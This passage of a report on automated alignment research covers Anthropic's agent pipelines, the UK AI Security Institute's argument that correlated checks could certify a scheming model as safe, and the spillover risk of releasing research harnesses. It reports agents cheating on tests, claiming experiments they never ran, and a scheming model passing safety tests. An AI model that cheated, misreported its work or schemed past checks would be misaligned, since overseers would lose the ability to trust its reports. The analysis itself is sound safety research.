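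The agent could create training data but could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the safety gap across the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

The gap between those two figures is probably larger than it looks. Petri was the independent check in the main experiments, but here the agent was optimising its Petri score directly, and the 65% is the best of 50 attempts. Anthropic's production training also has to deal with many problems outside these ten, including political bias. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the agent's improvements would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

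Outsiders cannot rerun this experiment. The closest public equivalents are two runs on the open models GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, in which Chen and colleagues had agents work on ten safety problems at once. Those problems only partly match the ten faults in the table. They include deception and sycophancy, but also self-harm and child safety, and they leave out reward hacking and power seeking. Each run used 96 H100 chips for seven days, eight for each of its twelve agents, so few academic groups could repeat one.

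In these runs, the highest-scoring submission on GLM-4-32B reached 48 on a combined measure of the gap closed, but the harness rejected it for refusing too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed reached 22. Readers cannot see this trade-off between closing the gap and answering harmless requests from the 65% alone. The harness applied a similar refusal check to Opus 4.8, and an outside reviewer with access to the rejected Opus 4.8 solutions could see whether the same trade-off appeared there.

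### Efficiency claims and a new title

The winning data for Opus 4.8 contained about 2,400 examples. Chen and colleagues compare this with two published training pipelines for open models. Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, about 125 times as many, and Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million human comparisons, nearly 600 times as many. The comparison is loose because those pipelines had broader aims and started from models with less alignment training.

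In its summary, Anthropic makes a much larger claim, that the solution is "roughly 15,000 times more efficient than our production alignment procedure". It does not define efficiency or show the calculation. If Anthropic means the number of training examples, the production procedure would use about 36 million, a figure that appears in neither document. Chen and colleagues' figure is the one to cite, because Anthropic's also leaves out the approximately 50 attempts needed to find the winning data, and the production procedure produced the safer model.

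Since August, the wording of the paper's title has changed from "Can Reliably Mitigate" to "Can Mitigate Well-Characterized". This drops a claim about consistency and limits the result to faults that researchers already know how to measure. The later version includes no explanation for the change. The last sentence of the abstract already used the phrase "well-characterized failures", so the new title may just match the paper's conclusion.

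The wording on capability also softened. In the August abstract, the agents are described as "preserving general capability", while the version that Chen and colleagues posted on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, under the old title, uses "largely preserving". The drop in instruction-following most likely explains the edit. Anthropic's summary still uses the stronger wording.

### What was released, and the missing discussion of risk

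Chen and colleagues released the code and benchmarks. Their appendix includes the instructions for agents that start from a human idea, an abridged version of the cheating monitor's prompt, and the complete mini-paper for the winning deception method.

That mini-paper fills a gap left by the April release, which did not even outline its best method. The deception method trains the model on its own honest answers. Some examples come in pairs that differ only in whether a planted statement is true. The model has to correct the false statement and accept the true one, so it cannot succeed by contradicting everything the user says. The mini-paper gives the number of examples, the learning rate and the parts of the model to train. A competent outsider could use that description to try to replicate the 82% result without Anthropic's code.

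Neither the paper nor Anthropic's summary mentions releasing the agents' transcripts or the trained weights. The weights matter less than they did in April, because retraining a small model takes only half an hour. The transcripts would be more useful for the reasons already given.

Training data alone would also be a poor substitute for a full recipe, at least for small models. On sycophancy, agents that could use any data but only ordinary fine-tuning closed at most 4.5% of the gap, while agents that could choose any training method closed 26%. This may not apply to larger models, since new data was enough to reach 65% in the Opus 4.8 experiment.

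The only reason Anthropic gives for publishing the harness is that others can build on it and use it to align their own models. Neither Anthropic nor Chen and colleagues discuss misuse or capability spillover. The paper's section on what could go wrong covers three dangers to a developer who uses the system as intended: faults that nobody has a test for, slow progress on faults that take days to appear, and agents that cheat.

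Publishing these recipes arguably carries little risk. The agents mostly refined techniques already in the literature. For example, 98% of the sycophancy methods used one published approach. The target models are also small and already open to anyone who wants to retrain them. The argument is weaker for the harness, because it can search for new methods on whatever tests its user supplies. Chen and colleagues come close to this issue when they warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. For the same reason, a user could easily find capability tests and have the harness search for methods that raise scores on them.

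## The UK AI Security Institute's case against trusting automated findings

Most of the doubts about Anthropic's two pipelines concern particular numbers, such as a lucky best score or a loose capability check, and outsiders could settle many of them if they had the right files. In May 2026, four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a more general objection. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a developer could check an automated researcher's results, find nothing wrong, and still conclude from them that a dangerous model is safe. They argue that this could happen even if the agents aren't sabotaging anything. If they are right, outsiders could miss some errors even if the developer published the full pipeline.

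### What the research has to establish

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bowkis and colleagues use a broader term, "overall safety assessment", which also covers a risk report or one person's judgement. Their assessment estimates the probability that the next AI agent is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective).

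The UK AI Security Institute describes a hypothetical chain of agents. Agent 0, which people have somehow confirmed is not scheming, helps to research the alignment of Agent 1. If the resulting assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which then helps to assess Agent 2. People hand over more of the work at each step. If an assessment is wrong but reassuring, the developer deploys a misaligned model and then uses it to help with the next assessment.

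The chain could also break because an agent sabotages the research or because nobody finds a way to align the next model. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside. If nobody finds a way to align the model, the developer at least knows that it has failed.

### Why the errors could go unnoticed

Researchers cannot safely test whether a powerful model would do serious harm by giving it the chance. They have to measure proxies instead, such as how honestly the model answers test questions, what probes detect in its internal activity, or how well a technique works on a "model organism" (a model deliberately given a fault). Someone must then judge how much the proxy reveals about the behaviour that matters. In the April study, for example, no score could show how well the small model stood in for human supervisors.

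Bowkis and colleagues call this kind of judgement a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. Fuzzy tasks lack the clear standards of success found in crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. People can still be good at some fuzzy tasks. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photo contains a bus, even without being able to state the rule. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, with little evidence, that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and special relativity in 1905.

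Since people make such errors too, the argument needs a reason to expect worse from agents. Besides the pressure to please reviewers, Bowkis and colleagues give several:

- Agents make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.
- Agents produce research faster than people can read it, and hurried reviewers miss more.
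- Agents may come to design the measurements as well as the methods. A subtle flaw in a measurement then spreads to every later study that tries to improve the score.
- Some solutions may depend on concepts that people cannot follow at all.

The last two describe a later stage of automation than Anthropic's pipelines, in which people still chose the tests.

Physicists gave up the aether because later experiments exposed the mistake. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, since they could discover that an assessment was overoptimistic only by deploying a misaligned model. This premise is persuasive for scheming, where the model would have a reason to behave well until it mattered. It is much weaker for sycophancy, which users meet every day, so a developer who ships a useless fix will probably find out without a catastrophe. The argument is therefore stronger against a claim that the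 next model is safe than against most of the individual fixes that Anthropic reported in August.

### Twenty checks that count as two

A safety case can be misleading even if each finding in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next agent is not scheming. The papers look convincing together, but if they all assume the same theory of how agents behave, an error in that theory would undermine all ten.

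The original example has no numbers, so the ones here are made up to illustrate how large the effect can be. Suppose a model is equally likely to be scheming or not. A model that isn't scheming passes every test, while a schemer passes each test half the time. After ten passes, the chance that the model is scheming is 1 in 1,025. Now add a 10% chance that the theory behind the tests is wrong, in which case a schemer passes all ten. The chance of scheming after ten passes is then about 9%. Passing ten more tests built on the same theory lowers it by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

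Statisticians have a standard formula for how much information correlated measurements carry. If n checks are equally precise and every pair of errors has correlation r, then:

effective number of independent checks = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A correlation of r between n checks multiplies the variance of their average by 1 + (n − 1)r, so the checks are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For 20 checks with a correlation of 0.5, that is 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more checks with the same correlation can never raise this number above 1/r, which here is 2. The correlation of 0.5 is an illustration. Bowkis and colleagues give neither this formula nor an estimate of the correlation between alignment findings.

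The UK AI Security Institute points out that findings can depend on each other even when no two are correlated. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins, the first result, the second result, and whether they match are three facts. Any two of them are independent, but together they determine the third. A reviewer who compared papers in pairs would miss this kind of dependence, and a large body of research could contain many cases of it. Reading only a few key papers would simplify the problem, but if an agent picks the papers, the reviewer has to trust its choice.

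Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how correlated AI models' errors are in practice by asking models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 questions that had already been resolved. The average correlation was 0.77, which by the formula makes three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the way he measures error inflates the figure for the models. He subtracts the outcome (0 or 1) from the forecast, so two forecasters who always answer 50% have perfectly correlated errors, even if 50% was the right answer each time. The models are also from the GPT-4o era.

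Better evidence comes from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The models' average errors on each question correlated at roughly 0.6 to 0.7 between pairs of models, after adjustments for extreme values and the size of the true answer. At a correlation of 0.65, fifteen models provide about as much information as one and a half independent models. Repeated answers from a single model varied independently around that model's usual error, so averaging them gave a more precise version of the same wrong answer. Errors were not noticeably more alike between models from the same family than between models from different families.

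*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

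None of these experiments involved alignment research, and errors in designing an experiment might vary more than errors about Colombian law. Still, the results make it hard to assume that a second company's model provides an independent check.

### What publication can repair

Published code lets outsiders find coding errors, and the agents' transcripts and logs let them find selective reporting. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine AI agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, using research directions that scientists on the original papers had proposed. Each agent had to submit its code and logs with its paper. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the logs. A reader with only the finished papers would have had trouble spotting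 either problem.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) explains that failing one criterion was enough to fail a submission, so the 114 that failed are not all equally bad. The grader, GPT-6 Astra, is an AI model that had written 15 of the submissions. It passed 11 of them, more than it passed for any other agent. Its papers may have been more honest, but a grader from another company would make the comparison between agents more convincing.

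Developers of research agents seldom publish records of this kind. For *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of "AI scientist" systems, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined the public materials for 24 systems that actually run:

| What the developers disclosed | Share of 24 systems |
|---|---|
| Code | 83% |
| Prompts | 71% |
| How they selected the reported result | 67% |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 38% |
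| Any method for checking that a finding is new | 38% |

Anthropic's April release fits this pattern. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code runs, so the 83% is an upper limit on the share of systems that outsiders can rerun. When a second person classified ten of the systems again from their abstracts, the two classifications agreed 90% of the time about what developers had released but only 60% of the time about novelty checks. The figures for code and traces are therefore more reliable than those in the last row.

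Nine of the surveyed systems fed their results back into new experiments. In seven, the feedback was an internal score or a similar automatic signal. Anthropic's two pipelines would fall into this group. For another system, the developers claimed a feedback loop but gave no evidence of how it worked. Only one, a materials-science platform from before the era of language models, used an outside check, a physical measurement, to choose its next experiment.

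Using different models and teams should reduce shared error somewhat, though less than the number of models suggests, and agreement between them is weak reassurance. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a way to detect shared errors by looking for contradictions that several models have in common, but this misses consistent mistakes, which produce no contradictions. A team that chooses its own test and its own way of measuring the fault is more likely to expose a problem than one that runs a new model in the original harness. Human reviewers are not fully independent either, and Bowkis and colleagues list their shared biases as a source of correlation.

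Publishing the code, transcripts and weights doesn't fix a bad proxy. If three benchmarks don't capture what people mean by sycophancy, disclosure lets everyone confirm the same misleading score. A weaker model can also be a bad proxy for a stronger one. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They estimate that 44% of the effects have largely disappeared, including six of the 11 about sycophancy and deception, and that another 34% have weakened.

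Most of the expired findings describe faults that newer models no longer have. Rerunning the original experiment on the original model could have reproduced the result without any sign that it would expire. Three effects grew stronger, including the tendency of AI judges to prefer their own output, which is directly relevant to pipelines in which the same company's models propose, approve and audit the methods.

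### What economists learn from rerunning the code

Economics offers a test of how far automated checking can get, because its leading journals have long required authors to publish replication packages containing their data and code. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) applied a language-model workflow to 4,452 packages from five top journals. The workflow reran the calculations, compared the results with the published ones, and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, more than three-quarters of the total.

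A flag means that the workflow's result didn't match the published one, not that the article's conclusion is wrong. The cause could be a misprint, a different software version, an outdated file in the package or a serious mistake, and the total of 3,460 doesn't distinguish between them. The workflow can also make mistakes.

The workflow is more likely to flag long articles because they contain more numbers to check. If an article contains 100 numbers and each has an independent 1.5% chance of a mismatch, 78% of such articles will get at least one flag, even though 98.5% of the numbers are fine. This may explain why a study done by people found much better results. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (*Nature*, 2026) reports that more than 85% of published claims were reproducible when researchers reran the analyses of 110 articles from journals that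 require authors to share data and code. The two results can both be right, because the study counted claims that held up, while the workflow's result counts articles with any discrepancy.

Schwartz and colleagues also used the packages to test how fragile the results were. In 963 of the 1,908 articles they tested, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate, though not necessarily the main one, by more than 100%. Readers would want to know that. The counts are provisional, especially for appendices, and the team had not released the workflow when the paper appeared. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.

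All of this depended on authors publishing their materials. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) describes a similar AI workflow for political science that succeeded on 87% of 92 studies. The failures came from incomplete replication materials, a problem that a disclosure rule can fix.

Automated checkers have also become much better at finding errors, which is the best evidence against general pessimism about AI-generated research. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured checkers' recall, the share of known errors found, on papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found around 30%. By July 2026, eighteen months later, the best model found 99% in papers with a single error. The paper tested only an earlier model for false alarms, so it does not show how often the best model's alarms are correct.

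The same two economists ran an AI checker on 1,000 AI-written papers, and 842 contained at least one severe error, according to *The Economist* (quoted in Cowen, 2026, *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*). A separate review of 100 papers accepted by top journals found a grave error in about one in ten, though *The Economist* warns that the two results are not directly comparable. Still, if AI can catch most of the errors in the bad papers it writes, a developer could use it to correct its automated research before publishing.

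But recall can be measured only for errors that someone has already identified. A checker can learn to notice that a regression omits a variable or that a table contradicts the text, but nobody has a verified answer to whether a test of honesty is evidence about a future model's honesty. Cowen's excerpt also includes the economist Alexis Akira Toda's finding, from looking at theory papers, that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but cannot yet reliably replace the person who suspects it.

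Rerunning an economics package has the same limitation. It shows whether the published numbers follow from the data and code, but not whether the data measure what the authors think they measure.

### Checking the work and checking the worker

One reply to Bowkis and colleagues is to automate the research that has objective tests and keep people in charge of the rest. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose proposals partly inspired the plan they criticise, is fairly optimistic about this. He divides research into three groups by how people can evaluate it. Some work improves a clear numerical score. Some resembles ordinary experimental science, where people have to interpret the results but can test their interpretations with further experiments. The third group is conceptual work, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, which people can mostly evaluate only by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith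 puts much of alignment research in the experimental group, where people have a good record, and he wants automated experimenters to find better ways of evaluating the conceptual part.

He also expects commercial pressure to help, because companies that want AI to design drugs or improve AI models need to know when its work is wrong and will spend money on the problem.

Bowkis and colleagues would accept some of this, but they don't think the division is clean. An agent that searches for a model's weaknesses has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what happens, even though its task appears crisp. Those decisions affect how much the result is worth. Carlsmith agrees that a safety case requires at least some conceptual work, because someone has to combine the experiments into an estimate of risk. The two sides disagree mainly about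 how much of that work people can do themselves before they need AI to help, which neither has measured.

Carlsmith's other distinction, between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it, is more useful for deciding what to disclose. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can check the equations or look into who wrote it and how. People use both kinds of evidence when they judge a colleague's research. They read the paper, but they also have some idea of whether the colleague was honestly trying to get it right. Evidence about the process is harder to get for an AI agent, so judging its research depends more on evaluating the output.

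Code, data and tests help outsiders evaluate the output of an automated pipeline. To evaluate the process, they would also need to know how the developer trained the agent, how it behaves when it can cheat, and how well it does on research problems with known answers. The harness reveals little of this. Anyone who pays for access to the agent can test some of its behavior and performance, but its training remains private unless the developer lets outside reviewers examine it.

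Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that would supply some of the missing evidence. In one, researchers give an agent the notes and code from a finished project that wasn't in its training data, then compare the agent's work with the known outcome. In another, a red team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a blue team tries to find them with help from other agents. A developer could publish the share of hidden errors its reviewers caught and still keep the agent, harness and monitor private. Readers would learn more about an unfamiliar finding from that figure than from another rerun of the finding's code.

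Evidence about the process is least reliable when an agent might be scheming, because a scheming agent has reason to do well on the exercises that produce this evidence. Evaluators would then have to rely mainly on the output, and Carlsmith would trust such agents, if at all, only with work that people can check very thoroughly.

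## Public research agents and the question of capability spillover

Outsiders can check an automated finding only if the developer releases material they can use to check it. The main argument against releasing a whole pipeline is capability spillover, the risk that other people could use it to make AI more capable instead of safer. How much a release helps those people depends on what tools they already have. Two months before Anthropic published its August harness, programmers had made thousands of copies of a free research agent whose only purpose is to improve a language model.

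### From a safety score to a capability score

A research loop optimizes whatever score its owner chooses. Neither the method nor the evaluator in the August harness is specific to safety. A method is a program that trains a model and returns the new weights, and the evaluator can use any test with a known perfect score.

The harness includes capability tests, which Chen and colleagues use to reject methods that damage the model. Someone who wanted a more capable model could probably make higher scores on these tests the goal with a small change to the code. They would also want to drop the rule against training on a stronger model's output, which is there so that any gain comes from the method itself.

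The direct danger is small at the scale of the main experiments. Half an hour of training on a model with two to seven billion parameters will not advance the frontier, and gains at that size may not carry over to large models. But users can raise the training budget, and a company with many chips could raise it a lot.

Keeping the harness private would not stop all spillover, because the training methods that agents discover can spread without it. How much these methods help capability work depends on the fault they fix. The recipe against sycophancy trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which is unlikely to make it better at chemistry. A fix for reward hacking, however, makes a model a better coding agent, because the model does what the user wants instead of exploiting a flawed test. Fixes for hallucination and prompt injection also make a model easier to sell.

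The April methods may be the clearest case of a safety result that could also be used to improve capabilities, since anyone with poor or expensive training labels would like to get more out of those labels. The August methods are similarly attractive because 74% of them use the target model's own output. A frontier developer has no stronger model to copy, so techniques that don't need one are more useful to it, whatever its goal.

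Agents also collect general training knowledge as they work. During the sycophancy run, one agent added to the shared survey an entry on how to stop a model from losing old abilities while it learns something new. Almost everyone who retrains models has this problem, and the entry includes a step-by-step recipe for addressing it. But the agent was summarising recent papers that anyone could already read, so publishing the survey would do little more than save other people some searching.

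Know-how about managing agents is the hardest kind of spillover to prevent, because it is in the written report. The April warning against fixed workflows is one example. Chen and colleagues add that exploring a wider range of ideas was not associated with higher scores, and that larger training sets did not help. They also tried two agents that could pursue only ideas an AI judge rated novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, well above the human ideas, which scored 36 and 41. With this restriction, the agents did at least as well on the tests they were optimising. In open conversation, the novel method was much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

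A capabilities team or a safety team that wanted to build its own harness could apply all of this after an afternoon's reading. A developer cannot easily write a report that helps only one of them.

### Three public research agents

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, automates the whole process of writing a machine-learning paper. It builds an archive of research directions, writes and runs code for an experiment, drafts the paper and reviews it. Sakana AI has put the code for both versions of the system on GitHub, along with papers it generated.

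The team submitted three of the AI Scientist's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the average acceptance threshold for human papers, but none met the main conference's considerably higher standard. Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, warn that such systems could overload reviewers and add noise to the scientific literature. Those harms come from producing too many papers. The AI Scientist gives only indirect help to a group that wants a better model rather than a paper about one.

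It would get more from autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. The agent has one graphics chip, one file of training code to edit and one number to lower. It changes the code, trains a small language model for a fixed time, reads the result, decides whether to keep the change and starts again. The number is bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text that it did not train on:

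bits per byte = −(sum of log₂ of the probability given to each correct token) / (number of bytes in the text)

A language model predicts text one chunk, or token, at a time. If it gives the correct token a probability of 1/16, the loss on that token is 4 bits, or 1 bit per byte if the token is four bytes long. Better predictions lower the bits-per-byte score. This score is about as pure a measure of capability as exists, and developers have used versions of it for years to decide which training changes to keep.

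According to the explainer *karpathy/autoresearch*, the tool consists of only a training script and a text file of instructions, with no complex system for coordinating agents. The user writes the instructions and designs the evaluation. A tutorial by freeCodeCamp, which teaches programming, says the tool works. However, improvements are hard to compare between users because each experiment runs for the same amount of time, so a faster chip does more training and favours different changes.

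By 10 June 2026, programmers had made 12,439 copies of the repository, according to legost.in's *autoresearch*. The count indicates interest, but not how many people ran it or whether it saved them time.

Inherent, a London start-up, released Faraday in August 2026 to replicate research results. Faraday reads a paper with one results figure blanked out and has an hour, one-seventh of a data-centre chip and internet access to produce the figure from its own experiments. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes 310 such tasks, made from 100 papers. Faraday is a fairly small model, with 27 billion parameters, that plans the work and passes most of the coding to OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5. During training, a judge model scored each attempt against a rubric for that task, which covers whether the agent really ran the experiment that the paper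 describes as well as whether the figure looks right.

By the judge's scores, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and on 60% of tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences. The 60% is the more reliable figure because Faraday had trained on the machine-learning tasks. On the tasks from other sciences, its average score was 6% better than Claude's and 8% better than GPT-5.5's. The judge is a reasonable measure of quality but not a great one. On tasks chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed, its rankings had a correlation of 0.19 with those of human experts, compared with only 0.30 among the experts (1 would mean identical rankings). The technology site i-SCOOP points out that no independent institution has validated the results.

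i-SCOOP describes Faraday as released but mentions no weights or code to download, and Falck and colleagues invite people with ideas for using it to email the company. They do publish the training recipe, including the base model, the learning rate and the two changes that kept training stable. A competitor could learn a good deal from that without ever touching the agent.

| Agent | Goal | What the public can get | Main result |
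|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | Write a complete machine-learning paper | Code for both versions and generated papers | One of three papers passed a workshop's average threshold |
| autoresearch | Lower a small model's bits per byte | The training script and instructions | It works, but scores depend on the user's chip |
| Faraday | Replicate a figure from a paper | The training recipe, in the paper | Beat two leading models on 60% of unfamiliar tasks |
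| August harness | Raise safety scores without a collapse in capability | Code and benchmarks | Closed 26% to 96% of the gap on ten faults |

### What an alignment harness adds

Autoresearch is already public, so a capabilities group doesn't need Anthropic's harness to get a loop that trains a model, reads a score and tries again. The August harness adds a literature survey, a forum where agents share results, a separate evaluator, a monitor that approves code, and the safety tests.

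The tests for faults such as deception do little to make a model more capable. The evaluator and the monitor are probably more useful to a capabilities group than anything else on the list. An agent that resubmits the same model until it gets a lucky score wastes computing power whether the score measures honesty or mathematics, and the basic public loop does much less to prevent this. The controls that make the safety results more trustworthy would therefore do the same for capability results.

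How much any of this would speed up capability research is unknown. Chen and colleagues tested removing parts of the harness, but only in single runs, which don't settle the question. Faraday offers some evidence that an agent's training matters more than the software around it. Before it was trained on replication tasks, the same small model, with the same simple harness and coding tool, was the weakest agent that Falck and colleagues tested. They also spent 24 rounds automatically rewriting the instructions for GPT-5.5 and gained almost nothing. If research agents in general work this way, a developer should worry less about releasing its harness than about releasing transcripts that could train the next agent.

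Faraday's tasks, however, have no simple score to optimize, and a good harness may matter more when there is one. A direct test would run the same agent in a bare loop like autoresearch and in the August harness, with equal computing budgets and bits per byte as the target. The difference between the final scores would measure what the harness adds to capability work. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, but a developer could run one before deciding whether to release.

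### Counting only what would not have happened anyway

The effect of a release doesn't include help that people would have got elsewhere. For example, if a release saves safety groups 1,000 hours of work, but public tools would have saved 200 of those hours anyway, the net gain for safety is 800 hours. If the same release saves capability groups 5,000 hours, but public tools would have saved 4,750 of them, the net gain for capability is 250 hours.

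The release does more harm than good only if an extra hour of capability work does more than 800 / 250 = 3.2 times as much harm as an extra hour of safety work does good. In general, if S and C are the safety and capability hours saved, and a and b are the shares of each that public tools would have saved anyway, then:

break-even ratio = S(1 − a) / (C(1 − b))

A higher ratio is better for release. Someone who looked only at the total hours would have seen five capability hours for every safety hour and decided to withhold. The two shares matter enormously, as the table shows for the same 1,000 and 5,000 hours:

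| Safety hours saved anyway | Capability hours saved anyway | Net safety hours | Net capability hours | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 800 | 50 | 16 |
| 20% | 95% | 800 | 250 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 90% | 800 | 500 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 80% | 800 | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 95% | 50 | 250 | 0.2 |

Anyone would have to guess at the 95% figure, and lowering it to 90% halves the ratio. In the last row, public tools serve safety groups as well as they serve capability groups, so the two shares cancel and the ratio falls to 1,000 / 5,000, or 0.2. The fact that tools are already public therefore justifies a release only if those tools leave safety groups with much more still to gain than capability groups.

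That is plausible for a set of validated deception tests but much less plausible for a general-purpose loop. A developer could do the calculation separately for each part of the pipeline, and might well decide to publish the tests and recipes but not the loop.

None of the inputs has been measured for any real release. Nobody has reported how many hours either Anthropic pipeline saved, who saved them, or what those people would have used instead. A survey of people who downloaded the code would give a rough estimate of the hours, and the comparison with a bare loop would help estimate the capability share. The shares also differ between users. A large AI company with its own research agents might gain nothing from the August harness, while a start-up or a university group could save months.

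The estimate also depends on timing. If free tools will match the harness within six months, only what people do in those six months can be attributed to the release. A survey also can't determine how much harm an hour of capability work does compared with the good of an hour of sycophancy research. People who agree on every other number can still disagree about whether to publish because they weigh that harm and good differently.

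### Arguments for withholding and for publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, decided in 2018 to withhold most of its work. Soares (2018), then its executive director, explained that under this "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

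Soares worried mainly that nobody can tell in advance where a deep insight will lead. Alignment theory, he suggested, might turn out like interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that tracks rounding errors but does nothing to make ordinary calculations faster. In that case, MIRI should publish everything. But it might instead turn out like probability theory, which cannot sort photographs of cats by itself but was central to developing the machine learning that can. Publishing could then speed up capability research years later in ways that nobody foresaw. Soares thought that this uncertainty called for delay, possibly a very long one.

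Secrecy also helped MIRI's researchers think. They had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to share, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. The new policy let them explore an idea before considering whether to publish it.

Soares expected withholding results to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and other researchers would make slower progress without its results. The longer MIRI waited to publish, the more likely someone else would waste time rediscovering them.

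Much of this reasoning does not apply to an automated pipeline. A harness's use for capability research is obvious on the day of release, so a developer can try to estimate it without waiting years to see where it leads. An AI agent presumably doesn't need a closed retreat either. But one difference favors withholding a harness. Soares said the danger from MIRI's theories would matter less if very capable AI was close, because the theories would not have time to influence capability research. A harness works on today's models immediately, so its danger would still matter on a short timeline.

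The best argument against withholding AI-generated research is that it prevents outside criticism, which such research needs more than most. MIRI's policy is also hard to evaluate because outsiders can't judge the value of results they have never seen. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the policy would at least produce evidence about the consequences of not publishing. It has produced less evidence than he might have hoped. MIRI later made policy and communications its top focus, but that doesn't show whether secrecy held the research back, prevented any harm or made no difference.

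Supporters of openness argue that restricting access to models slows alignment research more than capability research. In 2023, during the debate over whether companies should release model weights, the largest AI companies had perhaps a few hundred people working on alignment and interpretability. Far more academics and hobbyists could experiment with open models, and they were less likely to all pursue the same ideas. Capability work is also well funded and can often be done with paid access to a model, whereas most alignment work requires changing a model or looking inside it.

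This is a strong argument for releasing weights, at least while open models trail the best private ones. It is a weaker argument for releasing a harness, because the imbalance mostly disappears. Both kinds of researcher need the same things from a research loop, and both can run it with a commercial agent and an open target model. Openness still helps, because more people would look for bugs in the harness and find new faults to test. We cannot determine from the calculation above whether they would outnumber the people who use the harness to raise a capability score.

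*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes publishing alignment methods and keeping capabilities private, to get the benefits of both policies. It argues that alignment methods give a country no edge over its rivals and only make it less likely to lose control of its own AI, so a country gives up very little by sharing them, and everyone is safer if its rivals use them. For techniques that improve both alignment and capability, it recommends removing the details that help capability, and tolerating a small loss where that is impossible. An independent standards body would decide what counts as an alignment improvement.

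The capability-relevant detail in a research pipeline is the loop itself. Removing it leaves the tests, the discovered recipes and the report, which may be sensible to release but are not the pipeline. Alignment methods for several of the August faults, including hallucination and reward hacking, also help to build better products, despite the claim to the contrary. A defender of publication could fairly reply that these gains are small compared with the damage from every country developing its safety methods in secret. That seems right for the recipes. For the loop, it depends on how soon outsiders could build their own, which also determines whether withholding it achieves anything.

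Cotton-Barratt asks where people who care about alignment should put their effort. Automating empirical alignment research takes nearly the same abilities as automating capability research, so companies will develop those abilities anyway, and Cotton-Barratt does not consider speeding up that development a priority. Cotton-Barratt thinks it matters more to work out what the agents should measure, in preparation for a time when experiments are plentiful but good goals for them are scarce.

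Anthropic gives the opposing view in its summary of the August work, arguing that automating alignment research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, because safety research has to keep pace. Even if capability research produces the abilities, someone still has to write the safety tests, catch the agents that cheat and learn which results hold up on larger models, and a group that starts only when the agents are ready will be late. This is a good reason to build alignment pipelines early, but it supports publishing the tests more than publishing the search loop. Capability research probably won't produce the tests, whereas Cotton-Barratt expects it to produce the search loop anyway.

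## Red-team datasets and public auditing tools

Publishing a safety test is easier to justify than publishing the loop that optimises against it, but tests carry risks too. A test of harmful behaviour usually contains harmful requests, and it becomes less useful once models have learned its contents. Developers have had to weigh these problems since at least 2022, when Anthropic published thousands of attempts to make its own models misbehave.

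### Anthropic's red-team conversations, 2022

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. With a language model, the attackers try to get harmful output, and the developer uses what they find to make such output less likely. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 paid crowdworkers in the US red-teamed language models between November 2021 and June 2022.

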